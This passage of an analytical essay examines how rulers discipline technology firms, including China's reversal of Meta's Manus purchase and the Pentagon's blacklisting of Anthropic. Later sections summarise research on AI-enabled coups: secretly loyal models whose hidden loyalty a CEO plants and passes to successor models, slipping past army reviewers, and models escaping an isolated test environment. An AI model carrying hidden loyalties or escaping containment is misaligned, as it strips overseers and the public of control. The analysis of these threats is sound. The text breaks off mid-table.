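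How a company fares may depend less on whether it helped the ruler win than on whether he and his core supporters still need it to stay in power. A large technology company has probably grown rich under earlier governments, and it often has customers and employees who dislike the new leader. If it joins him late, his party or security services may still see it as part of the old elite. Its property would then be a useful gift for the ruler to give them, even if the company had made donations.

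### What insiders gain, and how rulers manage them

Allies who do count as insiders tend to receive their rewards gradually and through legal channels. Dan Cao and Roger Lagunoff model an autocrat who favours an in-group and decides in each period which assets are public, who owns the private ones and how strictly to enforce property rights. The autocrat first nationalises the previous elite's property, which can be popular. Courts and officials then slowly transfer it into the private hands of the new elite. The shrinking share of public wealth in Russia and China is consistent with the model, according to the American Economic Association's summary. But both countries were also leaving communism, which would have reduced public wealth in any case.

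Hungary's motorway concession resembles the later stage. The state kept the roads but gave insiders the income from running them for 35 years, after a tender with three bidders. In the model, this indirect way of rewarding insiders is wasteful because it puts assets in the wrong hands and slows growth. It also gives the insider a reason to keep obeying, because he is paid over time.

A ruler also has to stop his insiders from becoming too strong. Baturo and Olar compare dismissing officials with reshuffling them into posts of similar rank, and find the two about equally common. Dictators who relied on dismissals were more likely to lose office, and those who relied on reshuffles were less likely to. Between 1994 and 2020, Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of his security police, and only one retired on leaving the post. The others went on to jobs such as minister, ambassador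 or head of a state-owned company. None stayed long enough to build an independent following, but each could expect another good job.

Baturo and Olar control for failed coups and other threats, and check whether weak rulers dismiss more people, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect. They also study officials rather than business owners. A minister moved to another ministry keeps his rank and loses only his staff, but a ruler can't move a business owner without taking away the company that gives him power. The ruler can instead shift contracts between firms, giving each enough to stay loyal but never enough to become irreplaceable. This works only if several firms can do the job. If only one could, he would have to choose between tolerating its owner and removing him, and Baturo and Olar associate removal with a shorter stay in office for the ruler.

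### How far do land, banks and mines resemble technology firms?

Land and mines can't leave the country, and they keep producing under a new owner. Peru's labourers already knew how to farm the estates they received, and Yukos's wells kept producing oil for Rosneft. A technology company is worth less to whoever seizes it if its engineers leave, as many of Durov's engineers did. But Yandex's Russian business remained profitable after its sale, and nobody leaving Ant could take its users or licences abroad. Technology companies are probably more like banks than land, since customers who lose trust in a seized bank can withdraw their money.

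Putin and Orbán wanted to influence what ORT and Simicska's television channel broadcast, and new managers could change that within weeks. New managers could also quickly change what a social network or a news page shows. This is less true of a system that needs constant technical improvement, because the people who improve it have to be willing to stay.

A ruler can also divide land among thousands of families whose support he wants, but he can't divide a search engine that way. A technology firm's shares, jobs and contracts can reward a small circle, so seizing one would probably do more to please his close associates than to win over the wider public.

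The historical record may also miss the methods rulers now prefer. Liptrot counted forced sales but left out gradual changes in regulation unless they drove the investor away. That count would include a sale like Yandex's but not most of what happened to Ant. Expropriations peaked in the 1970s, when newly independent states were nationalising foreign companies, then fell sharply as governments tried to attract investment. They rose again after 2000, mostly in natural resources. Rates from those decades are therefore a poor guide to the danger a technology company faces today, although rulers' reasons for rewarding their backers and weakening their rivals have probably changed much less.

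## How are governments disciplining AI companies now?

Past cases involving land, banks and oil fields are an imperfect guide to how rulers will treat AI companies, but by the end of 2026 there were a few direct examples. China undid the sale of an AI start-up to Meta months after the deal had closed. The US government tried to stop every federal agency and military contractor from dealing with Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about different parts of that attempt. Russia has had less need to discipline its AI developers because the largest already belong to the state or to owners it accepts.

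### China as investor, regulator and customer

The Chinese state invests in AI companies, regulates them and buys from them. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines all three roles, using company constitutions, procurement contracts and case studies of firms such as Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek.

When the Chinese state invests in an AI company, it usually takes a minority stake. It can influence major decisions through board seats and preferred shares, but the founders often keep running the company day to day. As a regulator, Beijing sets national goals and leaves local governments to pursue them, mostly through subsidies, tax breaks and grants. Companies also help shape the rules. As a customer, the state tightly limits what suppliers may do with its data, so they often develop products with public data, synthetic data or their own.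 This casts some doubt on the idea that police contracts help Chinese AI firms mainly by giving them government data.

Cheng and Lim conclude that the relationship is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic", which is probably true of ordinary business. But a subsidy works best on a company that already wants roughly what the state wants, so it is weak evidence of who would win a conflict. Cheng and Lim also acknowledge that public documents don't show every channel of state influence.

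China has had binding rules on recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and on generative AI, which produces text and images, since August 2023. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must keep the output in line with "core socialist values", and many must also pass a security assessment before launch. A developer that refuses cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public there.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

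Manus is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025, two months after Manus launched, the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round. The company then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and re-incorporated in Singapore, which let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

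Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion, about four times its earlier valuation of $500 million. Chinese authorities soon began an investigation. In spring 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planner, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase on national security grounds. Meta maintained that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", as *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reported.

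Meta obeyed anyway, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It told some users it would delete everything they had created since the day of Meta's purchase and gave them until 23 August to make copies, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus attributed this to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" and did not name China. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal rare for such a prominent international deal.

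The three founders, Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao, have taken back control of the business, but its ownership is unsettled. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) mentions discussions that could make the Chinese technology company Tencent its largest shareholder. If that happens, a company that left China for foreign capital will have a Chinese owner that Beijing can easily pressure.

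The Manus case shows that moving abroad may do little to protect a company. Its owners had moved its staff and legal home out of China, and the buyer, Meta, was American. But Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China in 2024, which gave it a reason not to defy Beijing over a $2 billion purchase. The founders were also Chinese citizens. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that the authorities had barred Xiao and Ji from leaving China during the review of the sale. If that report is right, the state did not need power over the Singapore company because it had power over the people who ran it, a risk Pavel Durov avoided by staying out of Russia.

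The order disciplined Manus, but it probably wasn't political discipline. There is no sign that Manus's founders had criticised the leadership, and Beijing would probably have objected to the sale of any similar company. The order would be expropriation like the Yandex sale only if the founders and investors now have to sell to a Chinese buyer for much less than Meta paid.

### Which Chinese controls are actually rules?

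The order against Meta and the rules on algorithms and generative AI are binding, but China's limits on travel by AI staff are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. That March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports. Both reports describe instructions to particular people rather than a published, industry-wide travel ban.

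Informal travel limits can be more effective than published rules. An engineer who doesn't know whether he may travel can't easily appeal, and his employer can't plan around limits that haven't been stated. Such limits also make it harder for founders to leave with their engineers, the defence that served Durov and Arkady Volozh best.

In 2026 the Commerce Ministry reportedly also discussed restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced AI models and foreign funding of AI start-ups. A funding limit would have blocked Manus when it took money from Benchmark, instead of after its sale. A limit on access would be harder to enforce, at least for existing models, because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their systems. Beijing cannot recall copies already downloaded abroad.

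### The chips Beijing cannot order into existence

The American government has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on chips. Chinese developers therefore depend on the American government for access to advanced chips, as well as on their own government for permission to operate.

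Beijing has added restrictions of its own. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told China's largest technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in order to make them use Chinese chips instead. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that DeepSeek delayed a new model after trying to train it on Huawei's chips, as officials had encouraged, and went back to Nvidia's for training.

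If the report about DeepSeek is accurate, the state got the company to try the chips it wanted, but the model was delayed as a result. Officials could not make Huawei's chips work better that summer by issuing an order, whereas in Beijing's dispute with Ant, they knew how to write the rule they wanted and Ant could comply with it.

The shortage also gives ambitious companies a reason to leave or to train their models in foreign data centres, so Beijing needs stricter controls to keep them. Firms gain some bargaining power from this, because the state wants them to succeed against American competitors. They can use it to ask for help with chips and electricity, but it did not save the sale of Manus, and it should shrink as Chinese chips improve.

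### Does Russia have anyone left to discipline?

In November 2025 Vladimir Putin said Russia must not depend on foreign AI models and called for a national body to direct the development of Russian ones. He created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026. The commission can help the Kremlin coordinate ministries and large companies, but the state already had considerable power over the main developers.

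Sberbank, which makes the GigaChat models, is the clearest example. The state owns just over half of the bank, and its chief executive, German Gref, is a former economy minister. When Gref wants more computing power or a different rule, he is asking the bank's majority shareholder. He can argue with other officials, as he did when he defended Yandex in 2019, but in a dispute with Putin over GigaChat he would be an official arguing with his superior.

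Yandex, the other leading developer, is formally more independent than Sberbank because its managers and private investors own most of it. Since the 2024 sale, however, these owners have had little power to defy the Kremlin.

T-Bank, a large online bank that also develops language models, is privately owned too. Its founder, Oleg Tinkov, condemned the invasion of Ukraine in April 2022 and within days sold his 35 per cent stake to Vladimir Potanin, who later invested in Yandex. Tinkov said he had to accept about 3 per cent of the stake's real value because the Kremlin had threatened to nationalise the bank. This is his own account, but the speed of the sale makes it plausible. The discipline came before language models mattered very much, but whoever runs T-Bank's AI work now knows the risk of criticising the Kremlin.

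Russia still has small independent AI developers, and some might become important, but none is yet as important nationally as VKontakte was in 2011. The people most likely to refuse the Kremlin have sold their companies or left the country, so the lack of open conflict between the Kremlin and Russia's AI industry is poor evidence that they agree.

The Russian state controls these firms but still depends on foreign suppliers. Western sanctions limit Russia's access to advanced chips, and Yandex has said it began training one of its main models, YandexGPT 5 Pro, from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of 2024, Putin told the government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

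### What did the Pentagon want from Anthropic?

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is unusually well documented because the two sides went to court and had to produce their emails. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

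American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The company received a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its contract terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and even conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

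In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar language.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply goods needed for national defence.

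Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the act implies that it is too important to do without. They make more sense as two ways to discourage refusal.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company failed to cooperate during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

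Hegseth's announcement was potentially the most damaging penalty. The government can choose not to buy Claude, but his order would have stopped a company that sells engines to the air force, for example, from using Claude in its accounts department. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from customers connected with Hegseth's department.

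### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. A company can challenge an order issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's other claims went to Judge Lin in California.

| Government action | What it did | What the courts decided |
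|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | California: unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's directive, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | California: unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252, a defence procurement law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems | California: unlawful |
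| Order under the Supply Chain Security Act, 3 March | Excluded Claude from the department's supply chain | D.C. Circuit: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin suspended the first three measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Congress had given Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott a company. Her decision left the department free to switch from Claude to another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

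The government's case in California had narrowed by then. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, had first warned that the company might shut Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or monitor a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that the real danger was that Anthropic might secretly train the next version to refuse some tasks.

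This is a better argument than the first. The military can't tell from a model's weights how it will behave, and testing might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A company that considers certain lawful uses wrong has a stronger motive than its competitors to train its model to refuse them. But a company planning to do this secretly is unlikely to have spent months asking for the same limits in writing, and the government did not explain in its records why its own tests would be inadequate.

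The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the department. On 8 April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the court refused to suspend the order while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

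On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion. According to its ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design so that it would not perform authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Notice & Comment, *D.C. Circuit Review*).

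The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. Together they let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of work done for the department, but they do not let Hegseth forbid contractors from using it elsewhere in their businesses.

### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the armed forces fight, because they answer to voters, Congress and the courts, and a technology executive does not. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or to develop autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.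 On this view, the department was defending the principle that military decisions belong to the government, rather than a plan to do either thing.

The limits also raised practical worries. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company for permission if it ever needed an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group sympathetic to the administration, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

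Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets on its own, which is partly a technical judgement that Claude's maker is well placed to make. It also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. A government can lawfully hold many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI makes it easy to combine them for millions of people at once. Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would permit any use that lawmakers had not foreseen and so had not banned.

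The disagreement depends mainly on whether the law already forbids everything Anthropic feared. If it does, Anthropic's limits barely restricted the military further, and there was little reason to fight over them. If the law leaves gaps, someone has to decide what happens in them, and the government has the better claim in a democracy with functioning checks. That claim weakens if the executive is dismantling the checks, since the executive can then help decide what counts as lawful.

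Even if the government is right about who should decide, its argument only justifies switching to another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department do. The argument doesn't justify requiring the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, or requiring contractors to drop it in work unrelated to the military.

### Was it political discipline?

Under the test used for Ant and Yukos, the penalties were political discipline if a similar company that kept quiet would have escaped them. The government said it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly, but Lin didn't believe it. The limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael complained in his own memorandum that Anthropic had acted in an "increasingly hostile manner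 through the press".

Lin also noted that the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set that date three days earlier, which makes the timing weaker evidence. Michael's 4 March email to Amodei is more revealing. He wrote about a new contract that "we are very close here", even though the department had already designated Anthropic a risk and he had described the company as an unacceptable threat to national security.

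Anthropic would probably have lost its military contract whatever it said in public. The wider ban looks like political discipline, since officials would not have been about to sign a new agreement with a company they thought might sabotage their systems.

### What the other suppliers did

Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater".

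If OpenAI's account of its terms is accurate, the department accepted terms from OpenAI that were close to those it had punished another company for requesting. The wording may explain the different treatment, since a contract that repeats what the law requires gives the supplier no say of its own. How the two companies had treated the administration may also explain it, but the court records don't settle this.

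Anthropic's problem resembles that of magnates when a ruler needs only some of them. It would have been in a much stronger position if every capable developer had insisted on the same two limits, but they did not, and the government could replace it. Others in the industry did support Anthropic in court, which was a much smaller sacrifice than turning down the government's business. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity, and four technology trade associations, which feared that their own members might be next, filed another.

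The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed officials on it before making it available outside the company. Amodei met senior White House officials ten days after the announcement. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model. Mythos gave Anthropic a way to resume talks with the government within two months of the ban, but it did not lead the government to withdraw the designations.

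### Courts, but not an ally

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have fared far better than the founders who clashed with Putin or Xi. Amodei kept his job, his shares and his freedom, and he continued to criticise the government. Anthropic went to court, and within a month a judge had suspended most of the penalties against it. By contrast, Jack Ma's Ant Group never openly contested the halt to its listing, and Meta unwound its purchase of Manus without a public court battle.

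The courts did not fully protect Anthropic from the consequences of refusing. One of its partners had already moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model before Lin acted, and the Pentagon's exclusion has been in force for nine months. Other companies have seen the president threaten criminal consequences over a disagreement about contract terms. Some may decide to agree in advance, which would leave no court record.

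We also can't infer from this case how Trump would treat a company allied with him, because Anthropic had supplied the government but had not helped put him in power and did not depend on his favour. An ally might get a private warning instead of a public ban. It would also find it harder to sue, because it would risk all the other benefits of the alliance and could expect little sympathy from Trump's opponents.

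On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the court declines and the ruling stands, a future defence secretary could use the same power against a previously friendly supplier the first time it refuses the president something.

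## Would advanced AI change who needs whom?

The US government needed Anthropic for a few months after blacklisting it. In early March 2026, days after Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's AI, the Pentagon was still using it in the war with Iran, as Ticong reported in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026). The Pentagon had stopped by October, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), which cited the BBC. The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but took longer because Claude ran inside several of its systems.

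A firm allied with a ruler might supply much more than Claude, including machines that do the work of soldiers and officials. These could make the ruler depend on the firm, or free him from depending on anyone.

### Why AI firms might stay junior partners

The argument that AI firms would stay junior rests on four claims:

1. The ruler commands the police and the army, and he can change the law.
2. Data centres can't move, and they need electricity and permits that he controls.
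3. He can copy a model's weights once he has seized them.
4. If one firm disobeys him, he can hire a rival.

If all four are true, the firm's bargaining power is greatest before it delivers anything, and the firm loses that power once the ruler has working systems.

The claim about law is the best supported. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, as *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts. A supplier's ability to refuse can also become a legal reason to exclude it. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals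 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments have taken authority over the military uses of every technology that greatly affected state power, whoever invented it. The claim would be difficult to prove for every such technology, and authority over military uses still leaves a firm free to run the rest of its business. But it is hard to think of a government that let a private supplier decide how its army would use an important weapon.

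Force is less useful when a ruler needs people to invent things, though it sometimes works. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed the Tu-2 bomber while he was a prisoner. A ruler can force an AI company's researchers to work this way only if he catches them before they leave the country, and he may not be able to tell whether they are doing their best.

Controlling data centres also gives a ruler less of an advantage than it seems. He can cut off the electricity, but that would also stop any services he relies on, so the threat is convincing only if he can manage without them. He also needs new chips, and a ruler outside the United States and China might seize a data centre and then be unable to replace its equipment. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that those two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. Even there, a company may train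 its models partly abroad.

A ruler who has a model's weights can easily copy it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* notes that model weights can spread around the world within hours. But a firm can let officials use its model over the internet without giving them the weights, and it can cut off their access. The ruler is in a much stronger position if the firm has installed a copy on his own computers. Anthropic gave evidence in court that it could not alter or switch off a model the military had installed, so it could not enforce its limits by withdrawing the model.

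The claim about rivals has the most recent evidence. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, said that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He was defending his own decision, so this is weak evidence about quality. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home, but attributed the delay to government restrictions that prevented people from building agents, not to the replacement models.

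A ruler can switch suppliers only if rivals are willing to take the work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that other developers might fear revolts by their engineers, like the one in 2018 that made Google give up a contract to analyse drone footage. But the project continued without Google, and by 2026 the company was supplying the Pentagon with AI again.

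If every domestic firm refused, a ruler could use a model with published weights, which nobody can take back, but he would get a weaker system. In July 2026 British and American government testers tried one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten, although the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

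On this evidence, the ruler can usually take or replace what a firm has already built, but it is less certain that he can keep it up to date or know whose instructions it follows.

### What would make the ruler depend on the firm?

The Pentagon had depended on Anthropic more than its leaders realised. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, and Michael described a "whoa moment" when he warned them that they had no alternative, according to Fortune (2026). Other capable models existed, so the department only had to authorise and install them, which took months. It could not have done this if no rival had been close to Anthropic's level.

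Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer leading AI developers in future. Training costs are rising, a firm whose AI speeds up its own research could get far ahead of the others, and a government might merge the leading projects for security. A ruler who merged them to control AI more tightly would then depend on a single supplier. If he also came to rely on taxes from AI companies, he would need ordinary taxpayers less but would have to keep a few very important ones happy.

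The company that makes an AI model may be easier to replace than the contractor that builds on it. Contractors such as Palantir build military systems on other firms' models. Palantir's work moved off Claude months before the rest of the Pentagon had finished switching, and Palantir remained a contractor. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". If thousands of officials work through one contractor's software, that contractor may have more bargaining power than a developer whose model it can replace.

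A seized model would also become outdated if it stopped improving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5 times a year. It also estimated that better training methods made each unit of computing power about three times as effective each year, and that improvements after training added roughly another factor of three. Combined, these gains came to more than thirtyfold a year. At a thirtyfold rate, a model that stopped improving would have the equivalent of one-thirtieth of the newest model's training after a year, and one nine-hundredth after two.

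Those estimates date from early 2025, and a model with a thirtieth of the training isn't thirty times less useful. But the practical gap can still be large. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times more steps of a simulated attack than the best one from eighteen months earlier. A ruler who only wants to read his citizens' messages could use an old model for years, but he needs the updates if he has to defend his networks against a state with newer models.

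A ruler would no longer depend on an AI firm's engineers if AI could do their work. If he seized a system capable of improving itself and had enough chips, he could keep up without them. The firm's chief executive could also manage without the engineers, who are the people most likely to notice if he misused the system. So it matters a great deal who controls the best system when AI becomes able to replace them.

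Officials may also be unable to inspect the AI systems they run. Forethought points out that an auditor may have weaker AI than the developer, or less access to the model's training data and inner workings. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six government AI systems, including ones used in the United States, China and Russia. It found that users' failure to follow the rules could cancel out human oversight, and that systems run by the executive, especially in the military and security services, often escaped formal oversight altogether. A ruler who exempts his security services from outside scrutiny also loses the people who might have noticed a supplier tampering with their systems.

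But the supplier may also lack information. One person familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations told Axios that Anthropic probably couldn't see enough of the Pentagon's operations to know how the military was using Claude. A firm can't use its technology to restrain a ruler if it doesn't know when he has broken its rules.

The British East India Company became very powerful and still lost to the state. It had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took its pay, according to Gautam Mukunda's column in The Star, *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*. The company had ruled much of India for a century when Britain nationalised it after the Indian rebellion of 1857. An AI company whose systems ran the government's own army would be much closer to the centre of power than the East India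 Company was with its army in India.

### Replacing the people a ruler relies on

Even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, and businesses and generals are safer because the ruler can't do everything himself. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their 2025 Forethought report on coups that advanced AI could remove this restraint. They describe three risk factors, all of which require AI that is better than the top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

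The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a foreign crisis. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Nobody has to hide this loyalty, because a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces.

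The second is secret loyalty, which a company's chief executive is best placed to create. He could replace his engineers with AI that obeys him, then order it to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually to systems that an army buys. By then, the chief executive might be the only person who knows about it.

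The last danger is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's. A small group could use it to find legal loopholes, plan a campaign against its opponents, break into military systems or design weapons in secret. It could also use it to create the other two, for instance by asking how to get loyal robots into the army without alarming parliament.

AI like this would threaten a ruler's allies as well as his opponents, because he could replace his allies too. A firm that automates the army for him would therefore help remove the officers whose strength may have been protecting the firm. The firm's own employees would be no safer, since systems that can replace soldiers can probably replace engineers.

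Davidson compared the ruler's chances with the firm's in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast. The firm starts with exclusive access to its best models, while a ruler would have to demand access. But the ruler can ask for loyal machines openly, while the firm has to keep its plan secret for years. Someone might keep a copy of an old model and expose the hidden loyalty five years later with a better test. A general-purpose model would also have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems that all answered to the firm, without the army's reviewers noticing, because it wouldn't control every drone itself.

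Davidson knew of no weapons manufacturer that had used its products to seize power. He said this was because the weapons needed soldiers to operate them and armies bought from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the first obstacle, and a monopoly in advanced AI would remove the second. Unless both obstacles are removed, a ruler's route to power looks easier than an AI company's. Davidson thought the danger from rulers was especially high in fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia, where rulers have already concentrated much of the power.

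### What if neither side controls the systems?

A ruler and a firm could compete over AI that neither really controls. Veitch argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure over time because it can move across borders, a state can't frighten or imprison it, and it can only imitate loyalty to a party or nation. Veitch adds that it will put people out of work, leaving the government with more discontented citizens.

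Some of this is less of a problem for rulers than Veitch suggests. A developer can retrain a model or switch it off instead of punishing it. A ruler needs only reliable obedience from a machine, not sincere devotion. The largest models need many chips, which limits where a runaway copy could run undetected. Forethought takes the opposite view from Veitch on unemployed citizens, arguing that strikes and civil disobedience may fail once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Veitch could still be right about a period in which AI has taken many people's jobs but can't yet replace the police.

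The stronger part of the case is that AI systems don't always stay within the limits their operators intend. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Sovereign by necessity?* disputes press reports that the models had "gone rogue". It argues that they were following OpenAI's instructions to find complicated routes through a computer system, and that OpenAI had failed to enforce any boundaries. If so, the incident is poor evidence that AI has political aims of its own. It still gives good reason to think that a leading developer can lose control of its systems for a time, and most governments have less expertise than OpenAI.

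A ruler might not find out until too late that his robot army wasn't loyal. Davidson said the ruler could still use it to seize power, but he would be preparing the way for the AI to replace him.

Filan thought this danger might deter companies. A firm that can train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that the model is also deceiving the firm, and a chief executive with a pleasant life might not accept even a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Davidson replied that the firm could hold back some tests that it never trained the model to pass, and that a company selling the model has already accepted most of this risk. But he agreed that a firm planning a coup would want to put its AI into the army faster than its rivals, so fear of losing control could hold it back.

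### The ruler, the firm and the machines

In the earlier example of a ruling coalition, the ruler had a power of 5, the firm 4 and the army 3. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two always refused because it would be expelled next. The table shows what happens if machines take over all of the army's power. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure power this way.

| Who holds the army's power | Ruler's side | Firm's side | Result |
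|---|---|---|---|
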